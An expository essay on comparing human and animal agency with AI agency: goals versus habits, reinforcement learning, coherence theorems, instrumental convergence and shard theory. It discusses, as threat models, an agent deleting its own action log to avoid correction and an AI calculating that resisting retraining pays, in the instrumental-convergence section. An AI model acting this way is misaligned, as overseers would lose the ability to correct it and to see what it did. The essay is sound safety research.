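# Human cognition as a model for agency in AI safety

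## Agents, goals and goal-directed behaviour

In AI safety, an agent is a system whose choice of actions can be usefully explained in terms of goals and beliefs. A person who takes an umbrella because they expect rain is an agent in this sense. A large language model that books a flight by operating a web browser may be one too, though this is more debatable. Researchers dispute how much more a system needs to count as an agent. Scientists have studied humans and laboratory animals longer than any other agents, and safety researchers borrow from that work whenever they write of models that want, plan or deceive. Researchers also disagree sharply about whether findings about people and animals reveal much about machines.

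The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (here, a language model that runs commands over many steps) the job of tidying a server, and the agent deletes the log that records its own actions. It may have been pursuing the goal of avoiding correction, having learned in training that logs lead to correction. Or it may have been following a habit, because thousands of training tasks rewarded deleting old files and a folder full of them now triggers deletion regardless of the consequences. Or it may simply have failed at the task by mistaking the log for a temporary file.

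The right repair depends on whether the agent deletes files in pursuit of a goal, out of habit or by mistake. An agent with the goal of avoiding correction will look for another route once its owners block the delete command, so they have to change the goal or restrict what the agent can reach. If the deletion is a habit, blocking the command may well be enough, and retraining can target one response in one situation, but telling the agent that nobody wants the files deleted any more may have no effect. A mistake calls for better information or a more capable model. Making the goal-pursuing agent more capable would be the wrong repair, because it might then hide its deletions better.

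### Telling a goal from a habit

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. In the first half of the twentieth century, many held that reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a movement, and that the animal needs no idea of where its movements lead. Edward Tolman disagreed, claiming that a rat forms a map of its surroundings. Consistent with this, rats that had explored a maze without ever finding food there later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) trace modern tests of goal-directed behaviour back to this dispute. They also explain that experimenters switched from mazes to levers because a rat in a maze may merely be approaching cues it associates with food, which it would do whether or not approaching them helped.

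Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine count an action as goal-directed only if it depends on both the knowledge that it brings about an outcome and how much the animal currently wants that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these conditions the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A habit does not meet both criteria. Neither term implies consciousness; a rat pressing a lever has the relevant "belief" if its behaviour depends in the right way on what pressing the lever produces.

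Observation alone cannot show whether a behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of a light switch. Someone may flick it in order to read or because entering a dark room triggers the movement, and the two look identical. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes in response.

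*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes an experiment that Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived free, whatever the rats did. The experimenters then removed the lever and paired one kind of pellet with nausea until the rats refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had turned against the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats that had turned against the free pellet.

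Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Because no pellets arrived during the test, the rats could not discover then that pressing now brought something disgusting. They had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is bad. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation and still use it, often in a gentler form. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice that had earned one flavour of liquid food filled up on it for 45 minutes before the test, and after limited training they too pressed less. An outcome can also become more valuable. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press for either water or a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned the solution pressed harder, although neither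 liquid arrived.

Training in the 1981 experiments was short. Nelson reports that the rats earned 50 rewards at one press each and 50 more at an average of nine presses each. In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. One set of rats earned 100 rewards and another earned 500, with every press rewarded, and half of each set then learned to dislike the food. In a test without food, the 100-reward rats that disliked the food pressed significantly less than their untreated controls, while the 500-reward rats that disliked it pressed about as much as their controls. When Adams let the lever deliver food again, both groups that disliked it pressed less than the controls, which showed that the 500-reward rats had learned the dislike but had not acted on it in the earlier test.

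Adams's further experiments indicate that repetition alone does not explain how an action becomes a habit. Rats that made about as many presses as the 500-reward group, but for only 100 rewards, remained sensitive to the devaluation when they trained over two days and became insensitive when they trained over ten. In another experiment, Adams gave some rats most of their food free, with the lever out of reach, so that they ate as much as heavily trained rats but earned as little as lightly trained ones. These rats also became insensitive, so exposure to the reward evidently produced part of the effect that had seemed to come from repetition.

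Experimenters test the belief criterion separately, by changing what the action does while keeping the food equally attractive. In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers, then made presses on one delay the delivery of a sugar solution. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press the delaying lever less, while those that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

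Overtraining does not always produce habits, even in rats. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats on several actions and several rewards, and found that a heavily practised action was as sensitive to devaluation as a moderately practised one. The effect is even harder to produce in people. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts, and Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit. Researchers should therefore not assume that extended training will produce habits in a neural network.

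### Reward, value and utility at a fork in the path

Reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how a learner can use a numerical signal of success to learn which actions to take, gives these ideas an exact form. Suppose, for example, that a forager comes to a fork in a path every morning. The left path leads to a berry bush, which has ripe fruit on eight mornings in ten. The right path leads over a bare ridge to a grove that always has nuts. The signal is 10 for berries, 6 for nuts and 0 for everything else.

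Those numbers are rewards, and the rule that assigns them is the reward function. A programmer writes it for a machine; evolution built the forager's. The fork, the bush, the ridge and the grove are states, turning left or right is an action, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Value, in RL, means the total future reward that the learner predicts from a state or an action. The ridge has a reward of 0, because there is nothing to eat on it, and a value of 6, because the nuts lie beyond it. (In ordinary speech a person's values are what the person cares about, which is something else again.)

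A model-based learner works out values when it needs them, from a model of where each action leads. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the usual formula:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[r(s')+\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $T$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward there, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. With no discount ($\gamma=1$), turning left is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and turning right is worth 0 + 6 = 6, so the forager goes left.

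A model-free learner has no map. It stores a number for each action and corrects that number by the reward prediction error, which is the reward it got plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it had predicted. Much evidence suggests that bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine cells signal an error of this sort. Suppose the learner has stored 3 for turning right and 6 for being on the ridge. It turns right, reaches the ridge and eats nothing. The error is still positive, 0 + 6 − 3 = +3, because the learner expects more reward from the ridge than it had predicted for turning right. If it corrects by a tenth of the error each time, the number for turning right rises to 3.3. If it also tries both paths often enough, its numbers settle near 8 for left and 6 for right, and it goes left as the planner does.

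Now the forager eats berries from another bush and falls ill, so berries are worth 0 to it from then on. The model-based forager replaces the 10 with 0, calculates 0 for left and 6 for right, and turns right the next morning. The model-free forager still has 8 stored for left. It walks to the bush, finds nothing it wants and lowers the number to 7.2, then to 6.48 the next day and 5.83 the day after. It doesn't turn right until the fourth morning. The lightly trained rats behaved like the model-based forager, and Adams's overtrained rats behaved like the model-free one.

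Planning adapts immediately when circumstances change, but the tree of possible futures soon becomes too large for any memory to hold. Stored values take little computation to use but a lot of experience to correct. Dolan and Dayan pair model-based control with goal-directed action and model-free control with habit, as the two ends of a spectrum. People in laboratory tasks usually show a mixture of both.

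Perez and Dickinson point to a result that is hard to reconcile with this pairing. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared two schedules for rewarding rats for pressing. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after a delay. The experimenters matched the two groups for the probability that a press would produce food, so on the RL account the presses should have been equally valuable. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group. Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal tracks the correlation between its rate of pressing and its rate of reward. On a ratio schedule, pressing twice as often produces twice as much food, whereas on an interval schedule pressing faster soon produces no extra food, and the animal has little evidence that its pressing makes a difference. If they are right, whether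 a learner ends up with a goal or a habit depends on details of its training that the total amount of reward does not capture.

A utility function differs from all these numbers (Dolan and Dayan use "utilities" to mean immediate rewards). It is a single numerical ranking of outcomes, and an ideal agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Before the illness, a utility function with berries at 10, nuts at 6 and an empty stomach at 0 fits the behaviour of both foragers, although only the planner calculates and neither needs to store these values. After the illness, it no longer fits the model-free forager, which refuses berries when they are in front of it but keeps walking towards them past a turning that leads to nuts. No single ranking of berries and nuts explains both behaviours, unless the forager has also forgotten where the left path goes. Describing a system by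 a utility function is therefore a substantive claim that its choices all fit one ranking of outcomes, and a system can learn from reward for a long time without its choices fitting one.

Passing psychology's tests may not be enough for agency, either. Liljeholm observes that theories of goal-directed choice closely match what philosophers call the standard story of action, which holds that a bodily movement is an action if it is caused by a desire for some state of the world and a belief that the movement will bring that state about. She objects that action values mix up what an action does with what its effects are currently worth. Suppose the forager likes berries and nuts equally. Its two paths have the same value whether one always leads to berries and the other always to nuts, or each has an even chance of leading to either food. But if the forager tires of berries, it can reliably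 get nuts only in the first case. Liljeholm's own measure, instrumental divergence, is how much the outcome probabilities of the available actions differ, regardless of what the outcomes are worth. It is one bit in the first case and zero in the second. She proposes it as an index of agency but does not claim that agency consists of nothing else.

### Evidence, design and vocabulary

Safety researchers put the comparison with humans to three uses, and an analogy that succeeds in one can fail in another.

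Some treat human cognition as evidence about what learned minds are like. Few kinds of system have learned complicated goals, and people are the clearest case, so it is natural to look at how people acquired theirs. This use is the most demanding of the three, because the machine has to share whatever produced the finding in the human or animal. For example, Adams's rats stopped tracking the value of their food after 500 rewards. This is a reason to expect the same of a neural network only if the network's learning resembles the rats' in the relevant respect.

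Others look to brains for a design to copy. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* argues for drawing on animal brains in general, because animals are the only known successful autonomous agents and their behaviour stays coherent for long periods while they balance many competing objectives. The essay also claims that understanding how animals do this will help engineers align AI systems with human interests, but that claim needs more argument than the essay gives. Its opening example, a mouse that raids a pantry day after day, is an excellent model of persistence but a poor model of respect for human interests. Still, a brain's design can be worth copying even if it resembles no existing machine, provided it works outside the animal.

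Human psychology also supplies terms for describing machines, and this use of it depends least on machines resembling us internally. The outcome devaluation test doesn't depend on any fact about rat brains. In principle, an experimenter can apply it to anything that learns to act for an outcome whose value the experimenter can change. If a system passes the test and also finds a new route when someone blocks the old one, it is useful to say that it has a "goal", even if it works very differently from a brain. Similarly, a language model could have something worth calling a habit without having acquired it the way an overtrained rat does, in which case we couldn't rely on the rat experiments to learn how to prevent it.

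Researchers who compare human and AI agency fall roughly into six camps. One expects a sufficiently powerful AI to act as an ideal rational agent with a single utility function, and so regards human psychology as a poor guide to it. Proponents of shard theory compare AI training with a human lifetime of learning and expect both to produce many learned influences on decisions, each active only in some situations. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with future AI in mind, looks to the brain's innate reward system for ways to design safer AI. A fourth group thinks that language models pick up human-like agency from the human writing they are trained on. Advocates of active inference want one mathematical theory for brains and machines, in which perception and action both minimise a quantity called free energy. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that agency is a single property,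 and either divide it into separate capacities or treat talk of goals as a way of describing a system.

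## Powerful AI as an ideal rational agent, not a human-like one

The first camp predicts what a powerful AI will do by asking what any successful agent would have to do. They conclude that such an agent would have to maximise expected utility, whatever its training and internal workings. If they are right, the mathematics of rational choice is a better guide to powerful AI than experiments on rats or people. The camp's best-known members are the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

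### Four axioms and a utility function

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as one too. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the theorem's four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
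- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance $p$ of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z), for any $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

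An agent satisfies all four if and only if some utility function $u$ exists such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$.

The forager likes berries best, then nuts, then an empty stomach. Completeness and continuity imply that the forager is indifferent between a guaranteed meal of nuts and a gamble that yields berries with some probability and an empty stomach otherwise. If that probability is 0.6, nuts have a utility of 6 on a scale where berries are 10 and an empty stomach is 0. Independence then ensures that these utilities rank more complicated gambles correctly.

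The theorem gives no reason to expect a real machine to satisfy the axioms, so proponents of this view argue from what happens to agents that violate them.

### Paying to go in circles

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example of Omohundro's, in which an agent prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If it starts in San Jose with $100 and will gladly pay $5 for a taxi to a city it likes better, it rides to San Francisco, then to Oakland, then back to San Jose, where it has $85 and the same reason to set off again. It keeps circling until its money is gone, even though it preferred each ride to staying where it was. Philosophers call this a money pump.

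Any of the six consistent rankings of the three cities would stop the loss. Yudkowsky makes the same point about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where an ideal agent cannot use logic to work out which topping tastes best. The argument restricts how preferences fit together but not what an agent prefers. Bostrom similarly argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

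Yudkowsky treats the argument about circular preferences as one of a large family of "coherence theorems". Each is supposed to show that an agent which fails to maximise expected utility must sometimes lose out by its own standards. Omohundro made a similar claim earlier in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which describes circular preferences as the simplest weakness that others could exploit.

The camp then has to explain why a machine would lose its inconsistencies. Part of the answer is training, since a system that wastes resources going in circles has fewer left for completing tasks, and developers keep the versions that complete more. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates consistency with a program that stores Fibonacci numbers, each of which should equal the sum of the two before it. A model-free forager's stored values should fit together in a similar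 way, and learning from prediction errors gradually removes any conflict between them.

But training corrects only the inconsistencies that hurt performance during training. Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted, and their training could not have corrected this because the food had been good throughout. So those who expect powerful AI to be ideally rational also need to argue that it would correct itself. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI able to improve itself would clarify its goals, express them as a utility function and protect that function from change. An agent that noticed it was losing $15 a lap would have an obvious motive to make its preferences consistent.

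### What almost any goal recommends

If an AI is consistent and has some long-range goal, the camp's main prediction is instrumental convergence, the claim that most long-range goals give reason to seek the same means. Yudkowsky and Soares state it in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). For almost any goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it stays running, has ample resources, is free to act, and keeps that goal.

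Suppose an AI's utility is the number of theorems it proves. It expects to prove 1,000 if left alone, but only 10 if its developers carry out their plan to retrain it to write poetry. It judges both futures by its current utility function, so it sees retraining as a loss of 990 theorems, however much its later self might enjoy poetry. If it has a 5% chance of preventing the retraining and loses nothing by failing, the expected utility of trying is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 59.5, compared with 10 for going along, so a maximiser would try. It might not if failure carried a heavy penalty. Instrumental convergence therefore gives the AI a reason to resist correction, but other reasons can outweigh it.

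Yudkowsky and Soares make the point with a pill that would make you want to murder people. You would refuse it, even though the person you became would be glad to have taken it. Although they distrust human psychology as a guide to AI, they use this human example to illustrate a reason that applies to anything with a goal. They make no claim about how a machine would feel about the pill.

### Why people are a misleading guide

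Most people don't spend their lives gathering power. They feel for strangers, defer to others and often adopt new values from those around them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute much of this to accidents of human history.

*Human Values Are Contingent* traces kindness to the problem of predicting other members of the tribe. An early human could use its own brain as a model of someone else's, because the two brains worked alike. The imagined feelings were not kept fully separate from its own, so imagining another's pain hurt a little, and we still wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a general goodwill, at a stage when our ancestors could not yet solve the problems of group life by explicit reasoning. A species that was good at arithmetic before it formed large groups might instead have evolved exact loyalties, with more help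 for a relative who shares 50% of its inheritance than for one who shares 12.5%. An AI does not begin with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people without using itself as a model.

Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to end most slavery, and they doubt that history had to go that way. They think raising an AI like a child would not give it human values, because culture shaped people through the details of human brains. They also suspect that our readiness to pick up preferences from our surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure.

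Yudkowsky and Soares think deference would be even harder to build into a machine. An AI is corrigible if it reliably cooperates when its developers correct it or shut it down. But solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a developer's safeguard is an obstacle whenever it makes the task harder. Training for corrigibility therefore works against the habits of thought that make the AI useful. A narrow exception for the developers' interventions might be possible, but they expect it to be fragile.

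Yudkowsky and Soares compare someone who expects kindness in an AI to someone who has seen only human arms and expects a robot arm to contain blood. This is a fair warning that two systems can do the same job by different means, but it is weaker as a prediction. Engineers know that a robot arm has no blood because they chose its parts, but nobody chose the preferences inside a trained network, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe as grown rather than crafted. Their story about empathy is also, as they say, a guess. It is a good reason not to assume that an AI will be kind, but a much weaker reason to be sure that it won't be.

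A trace of kindness in a powerful AI might not be enough for people to fare well, even though the AI could spare a billionth of its resources to look after them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a slight concern for people getting what they want could take many forms. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or freeze our values as they stood in the 2020s. They add that its other preferences would distort its concern for us, much as people who love nature might still remove its parasites. Their argument depends on the AI being powerful enough to reshape the world and indifferent to being corrected.

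### Thornley's objection

Thornley disputes the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or lose out by their own standards. He examines the results that people cite for it and finds that none proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that bettors with inconsistent probabilities can face a sure loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

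Thornley doubts the completeness axiom most. An agent that has to pick between two things may still lack a preference between them, and it can lack one in two ways. The first is indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. The second is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after you add a dollar to the egg. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so it has no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

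There is a money pump for gaps as well. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, since it doesn't prefer what it had, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But its preferences never forced it to make either swap, whereas the traveller between the three cities acted on a strict preference every time. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never picks an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and a dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

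The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but as Thornley points out, the arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness. If completeness is rejected, those arguments no longer support the other three axioms.

One critic replied to Thornley by proving that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its strict preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function. The two ended up agreeing on most points, including that coherence alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous and that the case also needs an argument that the AI will have goals.

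### Committees and contracts

Wentworth once defended agents with incomplete preferences, arguing that one could model them as committees whose members each have a utility function and a veto. He thought a financial market was such a committee, since nobody can exploit it and yet no single utility function describes it. Soares talked him out of this, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the counterargument with an example in which John and David have to share a pizza. The table gives each man's utility for each topping.

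| Diner | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David get random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would both gain from making the two moves together. Before the offers start, they sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. If both give up their vetoes, the pair ranks all five toppings in a single order.

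Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has reason to close them, and that this is a problem for anyone hoping to use incomplete preferences for safety. Thornley's plan was to give an AI a preferential gap between shutting down and carrying on, so that it would have no reason to give up anything to influence which happened.

The contract depends on some odd assumptions, several of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The men ignore the future when they vote on a swap but plan for it when they sign, and they have to agree on which offers are likely. Petersen (*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, 2023) gives the agent more foresight and reaches the opposite conclusion. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, rules out any that was strictly worse than another at an earlier point, and picks freely among the acceptable ones that remain. Petersen proves that such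 an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. If it knows that a pepperoni offer will follow, it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni without deciding where anchovy ranks.

An agent with incomplete preferences might still end up acting like a maximiser after enough choices. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have set off for the water. For cases where the agent has not foreseen its options, Petersen proves a limit on how complete its preferences can become, however many choices it makes. The agent therefore stays free to choose either way, but its developers may not like the plan it picks.

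Gambles raise a further problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chances as the right, plus a dollar. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the left box, but others think it may take either. Any real AI would constantly face uncertainty, so this dispute bears on what an agent with gaps would do.

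### If the AI need not be a maximiser

Another objection to the camp's claim is that it is empty, because any behaviour maximises a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, reply that this objection fails if utility depends only on how things end up. For example, suppose a robot can move to any of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is. It chooses the kitchen over the hall when it starts in the kitchen, and the hall over the kitchen when it starts in the hall. This behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. The proof doesn't need a trader or fees, but it assumes a world without uncertainty.

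This shows that no non-trivial ranking explains the robot's choices, but not that the robot has lost anything it wanted. A robot with preferential gaps between the rooms would have lost nothing. Wentworth and Lorell would answer that coherence concerns the preferences an observer can infer from behaviour. On that reading, coherence is a useful test of whether a system is pursuing a distant outcome, but it gives little reason to think that the system must pursue one.

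Thornley's objection weakens the case for a single utility function more than it weakens the case for instrumental convergence. An agent with a few preferential gaps is like a committee whose members each have a veto, and such a committee will still vote for more money if every member can use it. The agent therefore still has reason to gather resources and keep running, unless one of its gaps is between shutting down and continuing to run. We shouldn't expect that gap to arise by chance.

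Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's, that coherence arguments imply a push towards consistently pursuing favoured outcomes. This push may be weak or opposed by other pressures, and its strength in real systems has to be determined by experiment. The danger also depends on the AI having goals about the distant future, since Wentworth and Lorell's theorem hardly restricts a system whose goals mainly concern its next step. The axioms cannot supply goals about the distant future, so these would have to come from training.

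## AI training compared with a human lifetime of learning

AI training can be compared with evolution, which shaped the human species over many generations, or with the learning a person does in a single lifetime. Both processes produced agents with goals, so either may help predict what goals training will give an AI. If training is like evolution, a network trained to pursue one goal may end up pursuing a quite different one. If it is like a lifetime of learning, a network's goals should depend on what it was doing and detecting when it was rewarded, and developers can influence that.

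### Selecting for one thing and getting another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a trained network would itself search for ways to achieve a goal. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it represents internally. The person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle was an optimiser, but the cap isn't, because it doesn't search for anything. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that do well on a task. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, the network's objective may differ from the training algorithm's.

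Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example. Natural selection roughly favours organisms that pass on more of their genes. Plants do so without trying to achieve anything. People make plans, but few plan to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. Later writers usually make the point with contraception. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, quotes Nate Soares's version to attack it. In that version, our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able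 to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to do these things for the sake of their genes. By analogy, training a network on X need not produce an agent whose goal is X.

Soares also expects what he calls a sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He thinks something similar happened to humans.

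In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe the comparison only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. One case shows that a mismatch is possible but not how often to expect one. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the argument, one character objects that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and that this experience contradicts such pessimism. But success at those tasks doesn't rule out a mismatch, since the maze agent would also look successful until the doors changed colour.

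### What a genome can specify

In the online essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that a human lifetime is a better precedent for AI training than evolution is. Quintin Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner was a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In their view, evolution corresponds most closely to choosing a network's architecture, learning rule and reward function, while training corresponds to the learning that happens in one brain once those are in place.

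The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, which is over 30,000 for every base pair. The genome is therefore too small to list the strength of each connection, which is one argument that most of what an adult knows has to come from learning. The genome's size alone doesn't show that values are learned, because a short set of instructions can build a large and intricate structure.

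Turner's more direct argument is that the genome cannot easily attach reactions to learned concepts, because where they will form in the brain is unpredictable. Developers who want an AI to value trees might reward it according to how many trees it believes exist, if they knew which part of the network would represent trees. But that part does not exist before training, and nobody can say where it will form. The genome has a similar problem with concepts such as death, family or being cheated. It can attach a reaction to sugar on the tongue, or to face-like patterns from the eye, because the wiring from the senses is predictable. People blind from birth still care about others, although their brains develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people represent other people could not explain this. Turner put the chance that the genome directly detects thoughts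 about several such concepts at about 3%.

That looks overconfident. One critic pointed out that a genome could in effect carry compressed examples of a thing and attach a reaction to whichever brain cells respond to them most strongly, wherever those cells are. Another noted that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and fear long before they had a large cortex. A brain that learns to predict the resulting bodily signals will connect its new concepts to them. For example, we feel fear in the body when we notice an armed stranger, although no gene describes a gun. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits more, but doubted that anyone had shown they give the genome access to learned concepts. Human values may well depend both on learning and on more innate machinery than a few simple rewards, including the social drives that Steven Byrnes proposes.

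### How a child comes to want lollipops

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises Pope and Turner's theory of what such learning produces. In their theory, human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* uses the example of a small child and a red lollipop to illustrate how shards form.

The child cries for no particular reason, and an adult brings a lollipop close. The child happens to reach for the lollipop and eat it. The sugar triggers an innate reward, which shard theorists call a reinforcement event. The brain then strengthens whatever activity led up to the reward, a step called credit assignment. Here that activity was roughly "there is a bright red disc in the middle of my view, so reach for it and eat it". Because this activity occurred while a red disc was in view, seeing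 another red disc tends to trigger it again.

Each success makes the response stronger. If crying often brings a red disc within reach, the brain strengthens the crying too, and the two responses form a chain. Meanwhile, the child is learning how the world works. Once it knows there are lollipops in the kitchen cupboard, thinking of the cupboard can activate the same influence, which now favours plans as well as movements. By this stage it is natural to say that the child wants lollipops.

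Other rewards produce other shards. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile activates the reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. Now suppose the friend is holding the last lollipop. Shard theorists describe the child's decision as a kind of bidding between influences. The lollipop shard might add 5 to the plan of snatching the lollipop and 2 to the plan of asking for a lick. The friendship shard might take 6 from snatching, because the friend would cry, and add 1 to asking. Snatching then scores −1 and asking scores 3, so the child asks. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

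A child's choice can depend on context. If the friend leaves the lollipop in a bag and goes outside, a child whose friendship shard is active only when the friend is in sight may eat it, even knowing that the friend will be upset later. An agent that maximised one utility function over outcomes would still give the friend's disappointment the same weight as before.

### The heritability of values

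The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory attributes too much to experience. He cites studies of heritability, which is the share of the differences between people in a trait that goes with genetic differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have almost all their DNA in common, with fraternal twins, who have on average half as much of the varying part in common. A simple estimate doubles the difference between the two correlations:

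$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

If identical twins' answers to a political questionnaire correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the heritability is 0.4. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and reports that moral intuitions, religiosity and tastes in food are also heritable. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, based on more than 14 million twin pairs, in which average heritability was 49%. Growing up in the same home typically had a negligible effect.

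Turner answers that a trait can be heritable without the genome specifying it directly. Mathematical ability appears to be heritable, but our ancestors faced no selection for algebra. Genes might instead affect how a brain region learns or how its cells first connect. Values could work similarly. A child whose genes make sugar taste sweeter would get larger rewards from lollipops and could come to want them more, even with no gene specifically for wanting lollipops. Miller himself notes that heritability explains variation between people, not how a trait develops, so his figures are compatible with values being learned.

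The finding about shared homes is harder for shard theory to explain, because if rewards in childhood form our values, we might expect children raised together to resemble each other more than they do. A shard theorist can reply that siblings have different friends and notice different things, but this makes the theory harder to test on people. Heritability also complicates plans to give an AI human values by copying how people acquire theirs. If small differences in innate settings can shift someone's politics or religion, developers may need to copy settings that nobody has yet identified.

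### What shard theory predicts about AI

If networks learn as shard theory says people do, training should give an AI several goals, each active only in some situations. These goals should reflect what the AI was perceiving and doing when it was rewarded, so they may not match the rule that computed the rewards. Whether an AI would come to want the reward itself is a separate dispute. Researchers should also be able to find and alter each goal separately, and Turner and colleagues reported doing so in a network that solves mazes.

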